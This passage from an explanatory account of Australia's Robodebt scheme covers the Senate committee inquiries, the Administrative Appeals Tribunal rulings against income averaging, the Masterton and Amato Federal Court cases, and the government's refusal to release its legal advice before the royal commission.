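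The royal commission's recommendations included a legal duty on department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman's own motion investigations. It also recommended that departments' legal divisions oversee replies to the Ombudsman and that departments log their communications with the office. In February 2017 DSS's lawyers had correctly said that both pieces of advice should be sent to the Ombudsman, but had left the decision to policy staff.

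The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that by 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, so the Commission made none of its own. Its statement does not cover recommendation 17.2, in which the royal commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

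## The Senate inquiries and the legal challenges

Glenn did not say in the report whether the law allowed averaging, but a Senate committee was already hearing from lawyers on that question. On 8 February 2017 the Senate had asked its Community Affairs References Committee to investigate the OCI. Rachel Siewert chaired the committee, and Labor, Greens and independent senators made up its majority. The inquiry's terms of reference, published in the committee's *Design, scope, cost-benefit analysis, contracts awarded and implementation*, covered error rates, Centrelink's review process and the government's response to people who had raised concerns.

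The committee held hearings around the country from March to May and received more than 120 submissions. People with debts could speak under their first names.

### Evidence to the first inquiry

Michael, who spoke in Brisbane, had received Centrelink payments for only about three months of the year in question. DHS's website showed his yearly income as $26,000, and he confirmed it because it matched his records to within a dollar or two. He received a decision on his phone within ten seconds. The system had assigned him an income of $1,000 for every fortnight of the year and calculated a debt of $3,000, which DHS cut to $50 after a review. "10 seconds of staff time would have been enough," he said, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of the committee's report.

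Other people spent far longer on their cases. Phoebe, a healthcare worker, estimated that she spent at least 100 hours challenging a debt of $14,576 that went back to 2010. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia described a client whose debt fell from about $14,000 to about $7,000 after it intervened. The client might have reduced it further, but she was "so exhausted by the process" that she paid money she did not believe she owed, which shows why payment was poor evidence that a debt was real.

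Some people were afraid to object. The National Union of Students said students had paid because they feared that disputing the debts would affect their future benefits. The head of the Victorian Council of Social Service said one woman with a false debt would not let her case be described, even anonymously, because of a "climate of fear". Several witnesses also raised the release of Andie Fox's personal information.

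This testimony, like the cases already published, could not show how common false debts were. Cassandra Goldie, who led the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), pointed out that the government did not know either. She treated the 20 per cent of people who had explained a discrepancy as proof of error, an interpretation Glenn rejected a month later. But she also said nobody knew how many of the other 80 per cent had been pursued for too much, or had agreed to repay debts that did not exist.

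DHS said it had later reduced only 3.5 per cent of 130,000 OCI debts to zero. That count left out debts like Michael's, which DHS had cut by about 98 per cent, and any false debt that nobody had challenged.

The tax office's evidence was more useful because it did not depend on who complained. Employers did not have to report when a job began or ended. In 2016, 49.1 per cent of the income records the tax office sent to DHS covered a full year, so DHS could not tell from them when during that year the person had earned the money.

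Questioned in public by the committee, Kathryn Campbell repeated her January assurance that DHS had not changed how it calculated debts. But when Siewert asked Malisa Golightly whether DHS had previously obtained records from employers, Golightly replied, "yes, we used to go to employers". She said DHS had always asked the individual first and was now trying to make it easier for everyone, but she had confirmed that DHS had dropped a check that could have prevented false debts.

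### What lawyers said about the debts

The president of the Law Society of South Australia told the committee that Centrelink, like anyone else claiming a debt, had to prove that it was owed. He said its process relied on assumptions instead of evidence. A barrister from the Australian Lawyers' Alliance said that making people prove they had no debt "has no basis in law". A DHS official replied that the burden of proof was the same as under the manual system, because DHS had always asked people for evidence of their income. This reply did not address the lawyers' point about what DHS could do when a person had no evidence to give.

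Victoria Legal Aid supplied a ruling from one of its cases, about a debt based on earnings spread equally over the year. A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal government decisions, found that this was "not consistent with the requirements of the legislation" and that Centrelink would have to get the pay records from the employer. The Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, another chapter of the committee's report, quotes the ruling at length without naming the member.

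The privacy regulator had separate concerns. It questioned whether averaging met the requirement in federal privacy law that agencies take reasonable steps to make sure personal information is accurate before they use it. DHS had also stopped using tax file numbers to match records. This took the programme outside a 1990 law that limited data matching to the previous four financial years, so DHS could go back six.

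### The 2017 report and the government's reply

The committee reported on 21 June 2017. It found "a fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage of the OCI, from design to debt collection, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*. It also identified a conflict of interest, because DHS recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their income.

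Three of its 21 recommendations would have stopped the false debts or corrected them:

- DHS should put the OCI on hold until it had fixed the unfairness and carried out the other recommendations.
- Specialist staff should immediately reassess every debt based on averaging, using income data from employers.
- DHS should again take full responsibility for calculating debts, based on "actual fortnightly earnings and not an assumed average".

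The Senate committee's recommendations went much further than Glenn's eight, which had left averaging in place. The committee wrote that no other party could legally assert a debt and require the other side to disprove it. It did not declare the debts unlawful, because it had no power to do so.

In a dissenting report, government senators Jonathon Duniam and Linda Reynolds denied that the process was unfair, saying that anyone with a debt could ask for a review. They also denied that DHS had reversed the burden of proof, and accused #NotMyDebt of trying to score political points. They relied heavily on Glenn for the accuracy of the debts, according to the Parliament of Australia, although he had not tested the legality of averaging or a sample of debts. But they agreed with the majority that DHS should use the information it already held before asking people to find it.

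Alan Tudge called the majority's report "politically motivated and factually inaccurate", according to Sadler's *Calling time on robo-debt scheme*. He too quoted Glenn's statement that OCI debts were accurate on the information available to DHS. iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program* reported that DHS was planning to expand the programme.

The government tabled its response on 28 September 2017. According to a later Senate summary, it did not adopt the recommendation to pause the scheme. DHS went on raising debts from averaged income for another two years. DHS had made smaller changes before the committee reported. It had started sending letters by registered mail, accepting bank statements instead of payslips, and giving people 28 days to reply instead of 21. It had also taken back about 6,600 debts from collectors because the people had never received its letters.

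### Terry Carney's tribunal decisions

The ruling that Victoria Legal Aid gave the committee was one of several against debts calculated by averaging income. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Comments from Opposition senators* later reported at least five such tribunal decisions in 2017 alone. The best-known critic on the tribunal was Terry Carney, a law professor who served on it for almost 40 years.

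Carney repeatedly ruled that Robodebts were not legally enforceable. He found that people did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging was not strong enough evidence of what they had earned. He later told the royal commission that he had been alarmed since reading the original budget papers, because "the legal foundation was completely missing", according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

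A decision by Carney could help the person who had appealed, but DHS did not treat it as a reason to change the scheme. The royal commission found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning" and continued to average incomes. The decisions were hard for others to find because the tribunal's first tier did not publish them. If DHS or DSS had appealed, the second tier would have dealt with the question publicly, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

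Carney said DHS normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but it never appealed a decision that a Robodebt was unenforceable. An appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk, whereas accepting a decision meant losing only one debt. The royal commission found that the lack of appeals had shielded DSS from bad publicity.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 decision that the debts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

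Secrecy only partly explains why the rulings had so little effect. From June 2017, anyone could read the passage in the Senate committee's report, including the ministers who had to respond to it. But the public could not see how many similar decisions there were. Community legal centres told the committee that few cases reached a hearing because DHS usually accepted a lower debt first.

Carney also argued in print that when people could not easily provide their records, the law had always required Centrelink to obtain them. On that view, when the committee recommended that DHS go back to using actual earnings, it was only asking DHS to obey the existing law. In an interview for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), he called the scheme "a complete breakdown of all the accountability checks and balances".

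The royal commission recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to departments' attention, so that officials could not ignore them again.

### The Masterton and Amato cases

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid began a Federal Court case for Madeleine Masterton, who disputed her Robodebt. A judgment from that court would be public and much harder for DHS to ignore. Masterton later said in Victoria Legal Aid's *Closing chapter crude and cruel robodebt* that the work needed to answer the debt notice was "incomprehensible", and she wondered how people with a disability or limited English had managed.

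The government withdrew Masterton's debt before the court could give judgment. This helped her, but it removed the dispute the court would have used to decide whether averaging was lawful. As in the tribunal, the government could drop a single debt and continue to use averaging.

Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato of Melbourne. The government had taken her tax refund to pay her alleged debt, so even if it cancelled the debt, she could still claim interest on the money.

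While that case was before the court, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on court cases, advised in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November, and on 27 November Justice Davies made orders in Amato's case that both sides had agreed to.

Under the orders, Amato's debt was "not validly made" because averaged tax office data could not establish that she owed anything, according to The Conversation's *The problem is not fixed*. The ten per cent recovery fee and the seizure of her tax refund were therefore also unlawful. The government agreed to pay her $92 in interest.

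The opposition senators wrote that the case had confirmed the whole programme was unlawful. The orders dealt only with Amato's debt, and there was no contested trial because the government had consented. But the same reasoning applied to any debt supported only by an average. The orders put that conclusion on the public record. The Solicitor-General had told the government the same thing about two months earlier, but that advice stayed confidential.

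Amato's case succeeded where the Senate committee had failed, although the committee had heard far more evidence. The committee could investigate without a lawsuit and publish what witnesses told it, but DHS could disregard its conclusions. The court could declare a debt invalid, but only if someone was willing to sue the government and the government did not end the dispute first. The consent orders also left out what ministers and officials had been told about the law and when, which the committee wanted to know.

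### The second inquiry and the withheld legal advice

The committee had opened another inquiry in July 2019, according to an Ombudsman's report that the blog barnoldlaw (2021) reproduced. The inquiry lasted almost three years, with 78 submissions and ten public hearings.

Witnesses described some of the same problems as in 2017. One advocacy service had a client with a brain injury who kept receiving calls demanding repayment, although her record showed that DHS had paused collection during a review. Centrelink first suggested the calls were a scam, then said a computer was making them and staff could not stop it. The committee also received evidence linking at least two suicides to the programme, and acknowledged that the causes of suicide are complex. Both accounts are in a chapter of the committee's final report that barnoldlaw reproduced in *Robodebt* (2022).

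Much of the inquiry became a dispute over documents. The committee asked whether the government had obtained legal advice on the scheme, how often and on what dates. Ministers refused to answer and claimed public interest immunity, arguing that releasing the information would harm the public. The committee rejected the first claim in an interim report of 11 February 2020. The Senate then ordered the government to answer the outstanding questions.

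In September 2020 the committee called for an independent review and an immediate end to the programme, according to The Canberra Times' *Senate demands feds robodebt legal advice*. The Senate also set a deadline of 6 October for an explanation of the immunity claims. A week after the deadline, the Australian Greens' *Government defies Senate and fails to provide information on legal advice* (2020) reported that Stuart Robert, the Minister for Government Services, had not complied.

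The documents the committee wanted included the February 2015 ministerial brief that recorded DSS's legal objection. The Ombudsman's office had long held a copy, but the Senate could not get one.

The government justified its refusals by saying that the documents could reveal Cabinet discussions, that its communications with its lawyers were confidential, and that disclosure could damage its position in court. Siewert replied that the Senate had never accepted lawyer-client confidentiality as a reason to withhold information from it, according to InnovationAus' *Govt keeps robodebt advice secret*.

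The argument about court cases was stronger while the class action was under way. In March 2020 Anne Ruston, the Minister for Families and Social Services, refused to tell a Senate committee hearing how many debts were in a group that Services Australia had identified. She said the number could help the class action's lawyers estimate the size of their claim. Three opposition senators answered that she had confused a risk to a fair trial, which the Senate could accept as a reason for secrecy, with a risk that the government would lose, which it could not. Most of the committee's members nevertheless decided not to take the matter to the Senate.

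The refusals continued after the class action had been settled. Government News reported that the government now said it might still face legal action. "The court case is over," Siewert said in the Australian Greens' *Senate Committee tables fourth interim report into robodebt* (2021). The government's prediction proved correct when Gordon Legal challenged the settlement in 2024, but the challenge also supports the opposition senators' distinction. Secrecy had protected the government from claims by people it had harmed, which is hard to describe as a public benefit.

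The Senate Community Affairs References Committee published its final report, *Accountability and justice* (2022), on 13 May 2022. The majority recommended only a royal commission, which could compel people to produce evidence. Government senators again dissented. The Coalition lost office that month, and the new Labor government set up the commission in August. The Australian Government (2022) formally agreed to the recommendation in October.

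The royal commission issued 180 notices to produce documents. In response, the government handed over more than 958,000, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).
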